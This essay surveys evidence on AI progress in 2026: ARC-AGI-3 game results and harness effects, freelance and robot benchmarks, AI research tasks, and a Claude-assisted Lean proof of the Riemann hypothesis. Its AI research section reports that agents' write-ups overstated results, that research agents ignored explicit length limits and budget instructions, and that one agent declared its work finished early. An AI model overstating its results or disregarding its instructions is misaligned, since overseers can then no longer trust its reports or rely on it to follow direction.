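Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) repeated his complaint that models lack basic learning abilities, and said that this makes them less productive. He called GPT-6 a narrow intelligence that can solve Millennium Prize problems, some of the most famous in mathematics, but "can't be my video editor". He has changed his estimate of how soon this will be remedied, and now thinks AI systems will become good enough at AI research to produce generally capable successors within about a year.

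That forecast assumes that automated researchers can make progress on learning, which requires a way to measure it. One measure Patel suggests is how fast a system masters a video game it has never seen.

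## How AI agents do on unfamiliar tasks

A test much like the one Patel suggests has existed since March 2026. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the series of puzzle tests Chollet began, made ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small video games without instructions. Other recent tests cover paid freelance work, control of a robot and AI research. In November, AI helped settle a mathematical problem that Smith had mentioned in 2006.

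### Games without instructions

The ARC-AGI-3 games are two-dimensional and turn-based. The player sees a grid, makes a move and sees how the grid changes. Nobody explains the controls or the goal, so the player has to work out both by experimenting and plan how to win. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the games assume only core knowledge, the kind of basic ideas that Chollet's earlier puzzles relied on.

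ARC Prize counts actions to measure how fast a player learns. Before the launch, about 500 members of the public, who were not chosen for their skill at puzzles, played the games. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it, and an agent that needs more actions scores lower. Since a player can learn about a game only by acting in it, the score roughly measures intelligence as Chollet defines it, which is efficiency at learning.

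People can solve every game, but the typical person doesn't score 100%, partly because the baseline excludes anyone who failed to finish a level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from records of play that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

The table shows how quickly AI models' scores rose. Zvi Mowshowitz reports the November figures in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (both 2026).

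| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best models at launch | under 1% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | – |

If the unpublished games are about as hard for people as the public ones, both November models beat the average tester even in the standard setup. In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they have grasped how a game works. It had expected models to keep needing much more trial and error than people.

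### What the software around the model adds

The 30-point difference between GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores comes from the harness, the software that shows the model each grid and passes on its moves. With ARC Prize's standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted harness also keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and replaces a long history with a summary.

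OpenAI noticed how much the harness mattered when GPT-5.6 Sol did badly in July. The standard harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and, once the record passed 175,000 characters, dropped the oldest part as well. The model had its recent moves and short notes but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

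The effect was even larger for GPT-6 Astra. With its reasoning setting at "none", it scored 35.2% in the standard harness and 96.7% in the adapted one. Raising the setting to the maximum added 27 points in the standard harness but only two in the adapted one. In the standard harness, the model probably used much of its reasoning to recover conclusions it had already reached.

This human help doesn't make Astra narrow, because it improves the system's memory rather than adding a great deal of knowledge about one game, as Deep Blue's engineers did with chess. The adapted harness contains nothing about any particular game, and OpenAI uses the same two settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool. The harness also brings Astra's conditions closer to those of the human players, who didn't forget their thoughts after every move.

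ARC Prize still has a good reason to keep the standard harness. It thinks a future AGI should be able to solve these games while deciding for itself what to write down. OpenAI found the memory problem by reading failed attempts at this particular benchmark. Nobody will have made that kind of repair for a task that no developer has looked at, and an agent with general intelligence ought to notice that its notes are inadequate and write better ones. Claude Fable 5.2's 79% suggests that models are getting better at this without help.

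The harness can matter more than the choice of model. Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16% to 99.95% by using its own harness. A low score in the standard setup is therefore weak evidence that a model can't learn new games.

GPT-6 Astra also built some of its own tools, which a fixed bundle of narrow programs couldn't have done. In the standard harness, it took notes in a shorthand it had made up, recording where objects were and which parts to extend or shorten, in what order. In a third setup, where it could run code, it played a maze game with guards and moving patrols. It wrote a program to find routes, added another for combat and a third for the patrols, and checked the programs' predictions against what happened.

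These results are strong evidence about learning speed and much weaker evidence about breadth. The games are all deterministic, have fixed goals, and take place on a grid. ARC Prize calls Astra's results a major milestone but doesn't claim the model is an AGI. The games themselves were new to the models, but the type of game was no longer new by November. Anyone can play 25 of them online, so developers could have trained their models on thousands of similar games, and no one could tell from the scores.

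### Freelance projects and a simulated robot

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests breadth more directly. It gives AI agents real freelance projects that people were paid to do, and measures how often the agent's result is at least as good as the professional's. When it was introduced in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

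This is a very large improvement in 13 months, on work that clients paid for. But a high score on one test can be a poor guide to performance on another. GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games in about half as many actions as people, but its freelance work matched a professional's only about one time in five. The index doesn't measure learning, because each project is a separate job with its own brief, and agents aren't tested on whether they do better on a client's fifth project than on the first. A client who can recognise bad work might still benefit from an agent that succeeds two times in five, since trying again is cheap, but other clients would be better off hiring a professional.

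A smaller test at Epoch AI, a research organisation, had a less impressive result. In *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Mantell and Stewart report that colleagues gave six models 11 tasks from Epoch AI's own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, to see whether AI could automate the organisation. They concluded that it could "not yet" do so.

Language models can also control a body. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis tested general-purpose language models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid robot. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate is plausibly between about 50% and 70%.

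That is good evidence of breadth, because the same model also plays unfamiliar games and writes code. It also counts somewhat against Hawkins's view that intelligence has to be built up through movement, since developers train language models mainly on text. But mistakes do less harm in a simulation than in a real kitchen, where a 61% success rate would be poor for a robot carrying hot soup. People also had to build the connection between the model and the robot's body, and the ARC-AGI-3 results show how much such design choices can affect performance.

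### AI research

Owen and Bye challenged AI agents to match Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a human-designed training method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol came closest, achieving 15% of the method's gain, while Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The agents' write-ups overstated these results.

Two newer models did better but still didn't fully solve the task. Their training data already covered the human method, so their higher scores could reflect either greater inventiveness or just a rough memory of what to build. A test like this stops measuring invention once the paper is in the models' training data, so its designers have to keep finding new papers.

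The agents that tried to answer the research questions behind two unpublished papers also had trouble using the resources they had. AI as Normal Technology reports that both spent less than half of their AI model budget, although their instructions encouraged them to spend it all. They also ignored explicit limits on paper length. One declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline, according to R&D World. Their tools for reviewing drafts identified many of the problems that human reviewers later raised, but the agents responded mostly by adding caveats.

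Agents do better on smaller pieces of research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the company's estimates of how often agents complete its own research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The rate also depended heavily on the kind of work:

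- monitoring a training run: 79%
- launching a training run: 35%
- writing code for the systems that run finished models: 25%

People still choose the questions and decide what to do with the answers. The tasks also come from inside a company that builds the agents and knows how to use them, so the rates may be lower elsewhere.

### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured, in effect, that prime numbers are spread along the number line as evenly as possible. Smith's examples of what a perfect solver of checkable problems could find include a proof of this conjecture, the Riemann hypothesis, in under 200 pages.

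On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with an internal version of Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The next day two groups from the Lean community announced that they had "full confidence" in it. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small program called the kernel checks every step against basic logical axioms. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. The checkers also had to confirm that Alpöge had proved the right statement, because Lean doesn't check whether the theorem at the top of a file is really the Riemann hypothesis. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted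 Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two independent tools confirmed that it matched the standard version in Lean's main library of mathematics.

In August, in an earlier attempt, the Anthropic employee who isn't a mathematician asked Claude to work on the hypothesis with very little steering. Claude didn't find a proof, but it found a related new result. Anthropic says Claude recommended having a human number theorist check the work. Alpöge and a colleague, Ralph Furman, then examined it.

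Alpöge gave Claude much more direction in the autumn. He started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics that mirrors the whole numbers. Stepanov's proof relies on a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge found a possible substitute, a long chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long it had to be.

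In a statement that thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes at length, Alpöge describes this as one of tens of such steps. He had already combined two quite different ideas in a simplified version of the problem, and he guided Claude to the matching situation in the real one. After that, he writes, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He admits that he isn't yet expert in the parts Claude worked out.

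Claude and Alpöge both contributed to the proof. Alpöge had wanted to solve this problem since he was a student, and few people were better prepared to choose an approach. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* notes that he hasn't revealed his prompts or how much computing he used, so outsiders can't measure either contribution. The two attempts suggest that his direction made a big difference, but the attempts also differed in other ways. The autumn attempt may have used a stronger model, and it could draw on new mathematics. On 6 October, the day the successful work began, OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians regard as a stepping stone to the full one.

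It is also unclear how new the ideas are. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, told the Hindustan Times (*AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*) that OpenAI's earlier proof used many things that people had already toyed with. At first glance, he thought the approach in Alpöge and Claude's proof was completely different. If he is right, the proof is further evidence against Roitblat's claim about unpublished insights.

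The proof has been getting shorter. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, had a version of about 76,000 lines by 25 November. It also reports that Alpöge was joking when he said a written version came to more than 250,000 pages. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has written a still-incomplete 265-page account of the ideas. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) reports that Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, published a six-page explanation of the central argument on 2 December.

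At 50 lines a page, even the 76,000-line version would fill about 1,500 pages, far more than Smith's 200. The length matters because Smith's imagined machine would always find a short proof if one existed, and could therefore do an enormous number of other things. Claude found a very long proof with an expert's help, and nobody knows how many other problems of this difficulty it would fail on. The result is one of the most impressive things an AI has done, but it evidently doesn't require anything close to a perfect solver.

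The proof is also weak evidence of broad ability. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that the intelligence needed for the proof doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. If so, models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

### Checkable and open-ended tasks

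Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable results and on open-ended ones. They accept that AI is a transformative technology, but expect the pace of human and organisational change to limit how quickly it has effects more than any lack of capability does. The chasm is one reason to expect such bottlenecks.

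Much of the evidence fits the idea that models do better on tasks where success is easy to check. They now do extremely well at proofs, which Lean can check, and at games, which show whether the player has won. The October newsletter that reported Epoch AI's verdict on its own jobs also reported that, in six months, the best models had gone from struggling at *Slay the Spire*, a difficult strategy game, to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. The agents that wrote research papers, where success is a matter of judgement, had papers rejected.

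But whether someone can check the answer doesn't fully explain how well agents do. The training-method test measured success with a number, and agents could run experiments to check their progress, yet the best of the models that hadn't seen the method got only 15% of the way. Programmers can usually test code by running it, but in OpenAI's figures, agents succeeded at writing one kind of code only 25% of the time, compared with 79% for monitoring a training run.

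The time each check takes may matter more. If testing one idea takes a minute of computing, an agent can test 1,440 ideas in a day. If each test is a six-hour training run, it can test four. An agent doing the second task has to be much better at choosing ideas, although both tasks are equally checkable in principle. On this account, there is no sharp line between the two kinds of task. A research paper that takes an expert reviewer several days to assess is much further along the same scale.

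It is harder to show that the gap is growing than that it exists. The Remote Labor Index is the best available series on work that no program can easily score, and its top result rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months. The best standard score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to 79% in eight months. The second rise is faster, but percentage points on the two tests aren't equivalent, so these figures can't show whether the gap has widened. The rejected papers can't either, because nobody has repeated that test with newer models. A better experiment would give agents the same projects with and without an automatic check, and repeat this with each new generation of models.

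Part of the apparent gap may come from measurement. A benchmark that a program can score is easy to run on every new model, so progress on checkable tasks shows up almost at once. The study of the two rejected papers, by contrast, took more than 100 hours of reading the agents' logs. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that even the skills used in AI research are getting harder to measure. ARC Prize is considering how its next benchmark could test open-ended innovation, where there may be no winning screen to show the agent or the tester that the agent has succeeded.
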